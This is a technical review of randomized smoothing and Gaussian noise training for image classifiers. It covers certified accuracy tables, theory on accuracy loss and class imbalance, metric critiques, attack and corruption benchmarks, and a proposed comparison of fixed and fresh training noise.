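Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy on 500 pictures from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 67% at radius 0 and 49% at radius 0.5. At σ = 0.5, it fell from 57% at radius 0 to 37% at 1.0 and 29% at 1.5. At σ = 1, it fell from 44% at radius 0 to 33% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The summary in their main text lists the 19% beside σ = 0.5, but 100,000 noisy copies of a picture are too few to certify a radius of 2.0 at that noise level, and their appendix lists the figure under σ = 1. With 500 pictures, each percentage has a standard error of about two points.

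### When training noise and voting noise differ

Cohen and colleagues also held the voting noise at σ = 0.5 and changed the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower when the two levels differed, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. One possible reason is that a network trained at σ = 0.25 has learned from noise vectors of length about 13.9, while those added for the vote have length about 27.7. Noise vectors at σ = 1 also have the wrong length, but training on them probably makes the network rely on coarse shapes that remain visible under lighter noise.

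Training on clean pictures is the extreme case of too little noise. Lin and colleagues certified networks trained with and without noise, using σ = 0.5 in the vote:

| Data and training | Radius 0 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 8.4% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 63.4% | 58.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
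| ImageNet, noisy | 56.5% | 55.4% | 52.7% | 45.4% | 34.6% |

The CIFAR-10 figures for training with noise are within about three points of those from 2019. The 8.4% for clean training is slightly worse than guessing among ten classes. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) showed how this happens by measuring accuracy separately for each class. With clean training and σ = 0.5 in the vote, the smoothed classifier was right on 98% of pictures in one CIFAR-10 class and on none in at least eight others, evidently because the network gave almost every noisy picture the same label.

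A network trained on fixed noise should not fail in this way, because all its training images had noise of the right length. It could still lose votes if it memorised the noise patterns.

### Why heavier noise costs accuracy

Matching the two noise levels doesn't prevent the fall from 83% to 47%. In *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses*, Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) attribute the fall to labels that a network can no longer learn once its training pictures overlap. They model noisy training with a simple rule: at a point $x$, every training picture $x_i$ adds weight to its own label, and the class with the largest total weight is chosen. For Gaussian noise, the weights are proportional to $\exp(-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/2\sigma^2)$, as in the unrestricted classifier trained on endless fresh noise.

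Gao and colleagues prove that, below a threshold noise level, the rule can reproduce any assignment of labels to the training pictures. Above that level, there is at least one assignment it cannot reproduce. The proof gives one picture a different label from all the others. That picture has weight 1 at its own position, so the rule mislabels it once the weights of the others there add up to more than 1. With two other pictures at a distance of 4, this happens when σ exceeds 3.4. With a thousand at that distance, it happens at about 1.1.

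The theorem shows only that heavy noise limits the labels the rule can fit. This limit could explain some of the lost accuracy, but the theorem does not show that the true labels of CIFAR-10 are among those the rule cannot fit. Real images with similar pixels often belong to the same class, in which case the neighbours' votes do no harm.

To test the theory on data without natural classes, Gao and colleagues randomly labelled the handwritten digits in MNIST. A small network trained without noise for 200 epochs fitted all the random labels in each of 30 trials. As the training noise grew, accuracy on the training pictures fell, while test accuracy stayed at about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. The vote lowered training accuracy further. Fixed noise would probably not lower training accuracy, since a network can memorise the stored pictures.

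They also trained networks with real labels on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of German traffic signs. Heavier noise lowered accuracy on both training and test pictures and narrowed the gap between them. A smaller gap means less overfitting, but both accuracies can still be low. Networks trained with noise resisted attacks fairly well even without the smoothing vote, particularly at low noise levels. The comparison with smoothed networks is imperfect because the two kinds of network faced different attacks.

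### Some classes lose more than others

Some classes lose more accuracy than others, which overall accuracy doesn't show. Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at noise levels up to 3, using the same level in training and voting. They recorded the accuracy of the weakest and strongest classes, and calculated the mean certified radius both with wrong answers counted as radius 0 and with wrong answers excluded.

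| Noise level σ | Weakest class | Strongest class | Mean radius, all pictures | Mean radius, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Cats were among the hardest images to classify. The last column keeps rising because heavier noise gives a larger radius to the images that the vote still classifies correctly, although there are fewer of them.

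Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the geometry of the class regions. Suppose the base classifier assigns one class inside a ball of radius R in d dimensions and other classes outside it. Noise has a length near σ√d. Once this exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the central point land outside the ball, so with two classes the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class. With R = 1 and 50 dimensions, they calculate that this happens at σ = 0.141. For c classes, they prove that the smoothed classifier never returns the inner class whenever σ exceeds $R\sqrt{c/d}$.

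Regions that extend to infinity can shrink too. If a region fits inside a narrow enough cone, the vote moves its tip inwards by a distance proportional to σ. With CIFAR-10's dimensions and ten classes, the angle between the cone's axis and its side can be up to 83 degrees, which makes the cone nearly a half-space. With two classes, any cone narrower than a half-space shrinks.

They conclude that a class region within the volume spanned by the training images can't be certified at σ = 0.708 or above. But Cohen and colleagues certified nearly half of the CIFAR-10 test images at σ = 1. The class regions of the latter network must therefore extend far beyond the clean images, as we would expect after training on noisy copies that lie in that outer space.

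Training on noise counteracts the shrinkage by expanding the regions, but the two effects don't cancel. Mohapatra and colleagues argue that noisy training expands compact classes more than spread-out ones, and at high noise levels a few compact classes can take over regions that belonged to neighbouring classes.

They also tried approximating the average over noise more closely by using 10, 25 or 50 noise draws per picture instead of the usual one. The table shows the accuracy of the weakest and strongest classes.

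| Noise draws per picture | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 | σ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67–94% | 55–90% | 46–84% | 22–73% |
| 10 | 76–96% | 68–92% | 51–84% | 28–74% |
| 25 | 78–96% | 65–93% | 52–81% | 27–72% |
| 50 | 68–97% | 48–84% | 0–87% | 3–64% |

Ten draws help the weakest class at every noise level, but less under heavy noise. Mohapatra and colleagues take the collapse at 50 draws as a sign of a fundamental problem with noisy training. The collapse may instead be a failure of optimisation, because 50 draws approximate the same average as 25, only slightly better, and that shouldn't make a class drop from 52% to zero.

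### When training noise should be lower than voting noise

Training with noise can also be worse than training without it. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* compares the smoothed classifier's error on clean inputs with and without training noise, for problems with two classes. The analysis assumes that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives, whether clean or noisy. Whether training noise raises or lowers this error depends on the interference distance, which is roughly the average distance between the separate regions of one of the classes.

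The paper proves that when that distance is large, any amount of training noise increases the error for some problems. For example, suppose that in one dimension class A occupies the interval from −1 to 1, class B occupies everything else, the data are spread evenly, and the vote uses σ = 1. If the base classifier is exactly right, the smoothed classifier returns A from about −0.93 to 0.93. Training at σ = 1 shrinks the base classifier's region for A to that smaller interval, and the vote then shrinks it again, to about −0.83 to 0.83.

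When the distance is small, training noise helps on some problems. Suppose class A fills only 60% of the interval from −1 to 1, in many thin stripes, with B in the gaps and everywhere outside. With a perfect base classifier, A never gets a majority of the vote. Even at the centre, only 68% of noisy copies stay within the interval and 60% of those land in a stripe, so A gets 41% of the vote.

Training noise just large enough to blur the stripes together makes the base classifier return A almost throughout the interval. A then gets about 68% of the vote at the centre, and the smoothed classifier is right on about 60% of the data in most of the interval instead of 40%. Training at σ = 1 would not have helped, because the blurred share of A at the centre would again be 41%. The best training noise in this example is well below the voting noise.

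The paper's experiments suggest that real images have small interference distances, so training noise helps. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowing the training and smoothing noise levels to differ also improved results. Cohen and colleagues found that equal levels did best, but they measured certified accuracy at a range of radii, whereas the theory concerns accuracy on clean inputs. The best training noise level may differ between these two measures.

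The assumption of perfect learning also removes the difference between fixed and fresh noise. With unlimited images, one noisy copy of each fully represents the noisy distribution, so drawing more adds nothing. The two methods can differ in certified accuracy only because real training sets are finite, so this theory can't predict which one does better.

### Lower variance gives a larger radius

In 2022, Horváth and colleagues proposed raising the vote share by using an ensemble of networks as the base classifier. Each noisy copy goes through every network, and the averaged scores decide its class.

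To see why this can increase the radius, take two classes and let the margin be the score of the right class minus that of the other. Suppose that over the noise the margin is Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. The right class then wins a share Φ(m/s) of the vote, and the certified radius is σm/s. Averaging k networks with the same m and s, and with a correlation ρ between their margins, leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the squared standard deviation to

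$$s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

With m = s, a single network gets 84% of the vote and a radius of 0.50 at σ = 0.5. Ten networks with a correlation of 0.5 get 91% and a radius of 0.67. Adding more networks can't raise the radius above 0.71, because the ensemble doesn't cancel fluctuations that the networks share.

In Lin and colleagues' comparison at σ = 0.5, the ensemble raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 63.4% to 68.8% at radius 0, from 41.4% to 48.4% at radius 0.5, and from 21.8% to 29.5% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 34.6% to 39.6%.

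This links certification to the variance that Yu and colleagues measured. Their variance is how much networks trained on different pictures disagree about a clean test picture, whereas s is how much one network's margin changes with the noise. An ensemble reduces the part of both that differs between its members. A single network's majority vote can't do this, because every noisy copy passes through the same weights. High variance with fixed noise might therefore mean small certified radii for single networks and unusually large gains from ensembles, but the ensemble results don't test this directly.

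### Certified accuracy in 2026

In Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the ensemble is among the best methods that certify by counting votes under equal noise on every pixel. Another method, which adds a regularising term to training, reached certified accuracy of 46.7% at radius 0.5 and 28.1% at 1.0 on CIFAR-10, five to eight points higher than plain training on noise. Statistical methods that use samples more efficiently have cut certification time per picture from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 with almost no change in certified accuracy. The comparison leaves out denoisers placed in front of the classifier.

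Lin and colleagues list far higher figures for two other methods, including UCAN, a 2025 method that uses asymmetric noise, with 83.3% at radius 0 and 74.0% at radius 1.0. If the noise level differs between pixels, the proof covers an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and the size of the largest ball inside it depends on the smallest noise level. A figure for such a method is comparable with the others only if it uses that ball's radius.

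The paper's own method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, has a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0 and 75.2% at radius 1.0 with a network trained on clean images. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the clean image, calculates how noise would spread the class scores, and samples from the resulting distribution instead of running the network on noisy copies. It then puts the share of samples in which the top class wins into the usual radius formula.

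These figures can't be certified accuracies of the majority vote, because in the same comparison, actual votes at the same noise level were right on only 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures when training used no noise. The approximation must therefore differ greatly from the vote it replaces. This is unsurprising, since a linear approximation holds for small changes and noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7. The confidence bound covers errors from sampling the approximate distribution, but not the error of the approximation itself. Lin and colleagues also prove a bound on a later step, which converts Gaussian scores into the distribution they sample, but that bound doesn't cover the linear step.

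Choosing a different noise level for each picture is another way to ease the trade-off between accuracy and radius. The theorem doesn't directly apply here, because it assumes that the noise level stays the same when an attacker changes the picture. On CIFAR-10, the noise vector has a length of about 27.7 at σ = 0.50 and 28.8 at σ = 0.52, and varies by only about 0.35 from draw to draw. A base classifier could usually distinguish the two levels by length alone, and a worst-case proof has to cover classifiers that change their answer based on the noise level. This problem grows with the number of pixels, so the method needs to limit how quickly the noise level can change between nearby pictures.

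### What the average radius hides

Many papers summarise certified robustness by the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as having radius 0. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences that proposed general smoothing methods. Ten used customised models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those based the claim on average radius, although their methods did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

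The problem is that the radius grows very steeply as the vote approaches unanimity. At σ = 1, raising the correct class's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76 to the radius. Raising it from zero to 76% adds only about 0.71, even though this corrects a wrong answer. A classifier that always returns the same class gets a unanimous vote on every input, so we can make its average radius as large as we like by using enough noisy copies.

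The number of copies can change which classifier looks better. Sun and colleagues take two equally common classes at σ = 1 and compare the trivial classifier with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every picture. With 50 copies, the trivial classifier has the larger average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies, the trivial classifier has the smaller one, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it is ahead again.

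Trained networks also show this bias towards easy pictures. On CIFAR-10, newer training methods had higher average radii than plain training on noise, but they gave the right class a vote share near zero on more pictures and above half on fewer. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each picture influenced the weights during training. In plain training at σ = 0.5, easy pictures had 0.45 times as much influence as difficult ones. In the method with the highest average radius of those compared, easy pictures had 4.28 times as much.

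They then deliberately exploited the metric by dropping difficult pictures during training, using easy ones more often, and choosing noise that pushed easy pictures closer to a unanimous vote. This gave the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10, without any attempt to make the network robust on difficult pictures.

Mohapatra and colleagues found the same weakness in a simpler setting. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 barely changed their average radius, from 0.51 to 0.50, but accuracy on the weakest class fell from 42.4% to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of vote shares. This would also be the most useful way to compare fixed and fresh noise, since fixed noise could barely affect the vote on easy images but make it unreliable on difficult ones.

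### The missing test of fixed noise

None of these studies compares the certified accuracy of networks trained on fixed and fresh noise. The experiment needs no new methods:

1. Train the same network on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, once with fresh noise and once with fixed noise. Store the fixed-noise pictures without compression or clipping.
2. Repeat each run several times, with a new draw of the fixed noise and new initial weights.
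3. Estimate vote shares on the test pictures with new noise at the training level, and run CERTIFY on a subset.
4. Measure accuracy on the training pictures twice, with the stored noise and with new noise.

The fourth step would show whether the network has memorised its noise. It has if it classifies nearly all the stored pictures correctly but often fails when the same pictures get new noise. If it does well on both but poorly on test pictures, the problem is ordinary overfitting to the pictures.

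Cohen and colleagues used random cropping and flipping in training. Applying these to stored noisy images would shift and mirror the noise along with the image. With the common four-pixel border, a 32-by-32 crop has 81 possible positions, which gives 162 versions of each stored image once flips are included. The noise would then not be strictly fixed and would be harder to memorise. A clean comparison would therefore omit both, and a second could include them to match ordinary practice.

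Certifying 500 test pictures takes only about two hours per network at the 15 seconds per picture that Cohen and colleagues needed. Estimating vote shares for all 10,000 pictures with 1,000 copies each would take about 25 minutes.

Training with fixed noise will probably give certified accuracy between that of clean training and that of fresh noise, falling furthest below fresh noise at high noise levels. The error rates that Yu and colleagues reported on clean pictures suggest this, but were measured without a vote. Training on ten or a hundred stored noisy copies of each picture would show how quickly any shortfall shrinks as the number of copies grows. An ensemble of networks trained on the same pictures, each with its own fixed noise, would show how much of the shortfall comes from memorised patterns that averaging can cancel.

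## Tests with attacks and corrupted images

A certificate gives a minimum distance to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, whereas a successful attack gives a maximum. If an attack finds an error at a distance of 0.3, the nearest error is at most 0.3 away, but a better attack might find a closer one. Measured accuracy under attack can therefore only fall as attacks improve.

These tests often use two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, changing every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit on the perturbation whenever a step exceeds it. Both are white-box attacks, meaning they use the network's weights. Black-box attacks don't use the weights and often compute the perturbation on a different network.

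### Bias and variance under attack

Yu and colleagues repeated their bias and variance measurements on attacked test images. They used the same decomposition, but each network $f_T$ classified $x+\delta_T$, where $\delta_T$ is the perturbation the attack found against that network, so the networks no longer classified identical images. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a limit on the change to any single pixel value.

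For networks trained on fresh noise and tested without a vote, variance fell as the training noise grew, at every attack strength, whereas on clean pictures it rose before falling. Bias rose with training noise under weak attacks, much as on clean pictures, but fell with it under strong ones. A plausible reason is that networks trained on little noise misclassify most strongly attacked pictures, so there are more errors that added noise could prevent.

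Bias and variance under attack can fall without the networks classifying more images correctly. If a strong attack pushes two networks to the same wrong class with full confidence, their bias is 2 and their variance is 0. If it pushes them to different wrong classes, the estimated bias and variance are both 1. Two networks that give each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 have a bias of 0.9 and a variance of 0, although their predictions are no better than chance. Some of the improvement under strong attacks could therefore come from lower confidence, and accuracy under attack would be needed to distinguish this from an increase in correct answers.

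Yu and colleagues give no such curves for fixed noise. The variance of fixed-noise networks could stay high under attack if the networks make confident mistakes that differ from one to the next, but this is a guess based on how they behave on clean images.

### Attacks on noise-trained networks without a vote

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat were early to propose Gaussian noise as a defence, in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They generated ten noisy copies of each training picture, at σ = 0.3 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and σ = 0.05 for CIFAR-10. This seems to be fixed noise with ten stored copies, though they don't state that the same copies were used in every epoch. All three worked at IBM, and the manual for IBM's toolbox, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), describes Gaussian augmentation as adding noisy copies to a dataset, which also suggests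 fixed noise.

The network always gave the same answer for a given picture, so the attacks did not have to deal with randomness. In a white-box test, probably on MNIST, Zantedeschi and colleagues increased an FGSM perturbation until the answer changed. The average perturbation needed, relative to the length of the picture, was 0.202 for an undefended network, 0.226 after adversarial training and 0.440 after training on noisy copies. Training on noisy copies also reduced the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST test pictures from 0.061 to 0.024, and Bishop's penalty on derivatives predicts a decrease.

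The CIFAR-10 results are less favourable. Here the perturbations came from a different, undefended network, and the table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.55 | 51.94 | 59.96 |
| Random noise, then FGSM | 57.22 | 63.25 | 71.93 |
| DeepFool | 77.76 | 71.17 | 76.80 |
| Jacobian saliency map | 76.85 | 70.48 | 76.45 |
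| Carlini–Wagner | 77.79 | 71.02 | 76.61 |

Noisy copies improved accuracy against the two FGSM attacks and slightly reduced it against the other three. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner find very small perturbations that fool the network they are prepared on, and these probably had little effect on other networks. The noisy copies did better than adversarial training in every row, but the adversarial training used only single-step FGSM examples, which made it much weaker than training against PGD.

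Training with noise does worse than a stronger version of adversarial training. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) further trained a 50-layer ImageNet network, adding Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 to half the images in each minibatch. Their objective averages over the noise, which implies that they used fresh rather than fixed noise. They attacked the network with PGD and a second gradient attack, again without a vote.

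| Training | Clean pictures | ℓ2 limit of 0.12 | ℓ∞ limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Fresh noise | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

Noise training gave nearly half the benefit of adversarial training under the ℓ2 limit and a quarter of it under the ℓ∞ limit. It did not lower clean accuracy, while adversarial training lowered it by about 15 points. But these perturbations are tiny. A change of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, still cut the noise-trained network's accuracy by 47 points.

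*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports a much larger gain. Training with noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy from 12.86% to 92.84% under attacks of length 0.15. The paper calls this training "Gaussian data augmentation", which could mean fresh or fixed noise. According to the paper, the training helps because the noise has a typical length of 4.8, so a perturbation of 0.15 lies well within the region the training pictures cover. But in the attacker's chosen direction the noise typically moves a picture by only 0.08, about half as far as the attack does, so the network must have generalised beyond the noise it usually met in that direction.

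### Attacks on a vote

Adding a vote makes a network harder to attack, but it also makes the results of attack tests less trustworthy. In *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Nemcovsky, Zheltonozhskii and colleagues (2019) added voting to networks that already had adversarial training. Most of these networks also had Gaussian noise in their weights, redrawn every time the network ran. The training noise was therefore fresh, but it was mainly in the weights rather than the images. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for a 20-layer network under a seven-step PGD attack with the usual limit of 8/255.

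| Method | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 39.1% |
| With weight noise, one answer | 78.5% | 48.8% |
| With weight noise, vote of 512 | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| The same vote with input noise at σ = 0.24 | 81.4% | 55.9% |

The vote raised accuracy under attack about seven points above what weight noise had achieved, and more than half of that gain came without any noise on the picture. Nemcovsky and colleagues then trained the network further with fresh Gaussian noise on the pictures, the closest they came to the training used in randomised smoothing. At the best noise level for voting, the network's accuracy under attack was 55.2%, no better than without this extra training. They suggest that the two kinds of noise may have interfered with each other.

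The added noise and vote also helped less when the baseline was stronger. With a larger network and TRADES, an improved form of adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 56.5% without them and 56.8% with them. Another form of adversarial training reached 57.3% without the vote.

In the main tests, the attack calculated each step from a single draw of the noise, while the defence could average over hundreds. Nemcovsky and colleagues concede in an appendix that this resembles gradient obfuscation, in which misleading gradients keep an attack from finding nearby errors. They also tried attacks that averaged the gradient over eight draws at each step. For the same amount of computation, these were no more effective than ordinary PGD, and voting still helped. But eight draws is few compared with a vote over 512, and the comparison stopped at about 200 gradient calculations per image.

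Under a black-box attack, which needs no gradients from the network, accuracy was 33.1% after adversarial training. With weight and input noise, it was 48.8% for a single answer and 51.6% for a vote of eight. This is some evidence that misleading gradients don't explain the whole benefit, though random answers can also hinder a black-box attack.

Gains of this kind are open to doubt because attackers have often defeated uncertified random defences by averaging over the internal noise, as Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) note in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. Their method draws fresh noise in both training and prediction, but in a network whose layers limit how much a small input change can alter the output. They report accuracy gains of up to about 3.1% over earlier defences under strong ℓ∞ attacks, with the largest gain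 on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images. The method combines several new components, so the gain can't be credited to noise alone.

Benchmarks still compare smoothing and adversarial training as alternative defences. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) does so on CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions. It also describes a 2024 study of traffic signs by Ibrahum and colleagues, in which smoothing was often the stronger defence. Such a ranking depends heavily on whether the attacks averaged over the noise. It also reflects the whole method, including the vote, so it can't show how much the training noise contributes.

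### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Random noise and deliberate attacks look like separate problems, but Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they are closely connected. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong at noise level σ. If its boundary is flat, the nearest error lies at a distance of

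$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

Ford and colleagues estimate the distance from an image to the base classifier's nearest error as $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the error rate under Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. The noise has a length of about 5.5 on CIFAR-10, so the estimated nearest error is more than twenty times closer than a typical noisy image. For a smoothed classifier with two classes, the same formula with $p_A = 1-\mu$ gives the certified radius, which is a guaranteed minimum rather than an estimate.

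They tested the estimate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, including some trained on noise. For that training, their code drew new noise independently for every picture in every minibatch, each time at a new level between zero and a set maximum. For most test pictures, the nearest error that PGD could find was at roughly the distance given by the flat-boundary formula. Noise training and adversarial training both increased this distance. Adversarial training increased it more, but noise training did more to reduce errors in noise.

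The estimate can miss much closer errors on a single picture. In one example at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda as a miniature poodle. By the formula, the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack targeting that class found one at 0.189. An attack targeting any class found an error at 0.024.

If a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$. This holds for every classifier, however it was trained. At σ = 0.25, the distance is at most 0.32 for an error rate of 10% and at most 0.58 for an error rate of 1%. This bound lets us compare fixed and fresh noise without running an attack. If the fixed-noise network makes more errors on new noise than the fresh-noise network, the upper bound for its noisy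 pictures is smaller. A low error rate raises the bound but doesn't guarantee that errors are far away.

Networks trained with fresh noise still misclassify many noisy test images. Ford and colleagues trained the same type of network as Yu and colleagues, using all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. At σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%.

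### Blur, fog and sensor noise

The corruption benchmarks CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply ordinary kinds of damage to test pictures, such as blur, fog and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. Fresh-noise training had an uneven effect in Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, which are averaged over severities. The noise level in the last column varied between 0 and 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Fresh noise |
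|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random variation in light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixels) | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
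| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over all types tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Raising the maximum noise level to 0.4 lowered average accuracy to 74.7%, which is below the average for ordinary training, and lowered accuracy on low-contrast pictures to 41.5%. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training and 19.4% with noise up to 0.1. Ford and colleagues do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that training with noise makes a network ignore small differences between pixels, which are all that remain of the object in fog or low contrast.

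Rusak and colleagues found a better balance on ImageNet-C by keeping half of each minibatch clean. Since Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions, they also reported averages that excluded the noise corruptions.

| Training | Clean pictures | All corruptions | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Fresh noise at σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
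| Fresh noise at several levels | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Noise training therefore helped with types of damage absent from training, but the gain was 4.8 points, compared with 10.2 across all corruptions. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each picture, did better than noise training when the noise types were left out. Rusak and colleagues' best method combined training on noise that a second network had learned to make harmful with training on pictures repainted in random styles. It reached 52.6% accuracy on all corruptions and 50.6% without the noise types. They acknowledge that other methods did better on some corruptions, such as motion and zoom blur. These figures show the state of the art in 2020 on a 50-layer network.

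The two studies disagree about adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found that it improved the CIFAR-10-C average, while Rusak and colleagues found that it cut ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 29.1%. The adversarially trained ImageNet network was also much less accurate on clean pictures, which probably accounts for some of the fall. Yu and colleagues measured bias and variance on CIFAR-10-C for adversarial training and AugMix, but not for either kind of Gaussian noise. They found that adversarial training with small perturbations gave lower bias and lower variance than ordinary training.

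File format can affect accuracy as much as training does. Ford and colleagues' noise-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 57% of images with the most severe Gaussian noise when the program added the noise in memory, but only 10% of the published versions, which were saved as JPEG files. The two sets look almost the same to a person. The JPEG files in Yu and colleagues' fixed-noise experiment are therefore more of a concern, because compressed noise can be a very different input for a network. Yu and colleagues used clean test images, so the size of the effect in their experiment is unknown.

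### Testing fixed noise fairly

The attack results of Zantedeschi and colleagues are the closest thing here to evidence on fixed noise. They suggest that a few stored copies can protect against weak attacks, but ten copies are harder to memorise than one, and the noise level, σ = 0.05, is well below those at which Yu and colleagues found a large difference. Without a fresh-noise network for comparison, the results can't show how much robustness was lost by storing the copies.

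A direct comparison would attack both kinds of network with the same perturbation limits, first without a vote. Fixed-noise networks may need care because they tend to be overconfident. When a network gives its predicted class a probability close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is close to zero, and rounding errors can send the attack in useless directions. The network would then seem robust only because the attack had stalled. Using the difference between raw class scores (logits) as the attack's loss avoids much of this problem. Several random starting points and a black-box attack would provide further checks.

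Ford and colleagues propose accuracy on images with Gaussian noise as another check on defences. They found that several published defences that had only appeared to stop attacks did not improve this accuracy. The check is less useful here because both kinds of network were trained on Gaussian noise. Robustness to attacks also does not always bring robustness to noise. One adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks but correctly classified only 78.2% of images with noise at σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

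If the comparison includes a majority vote over noisy copies of each image, the attack should average its gradients over many noise draws, adding more until accuracy stops falling. Every successful attack is a real error, so the result could show that a fixed-noise network is easier to fool than a fresh-noise one. If the attack fails on both networks, their nearest errors could still be at very different distances from the original image.
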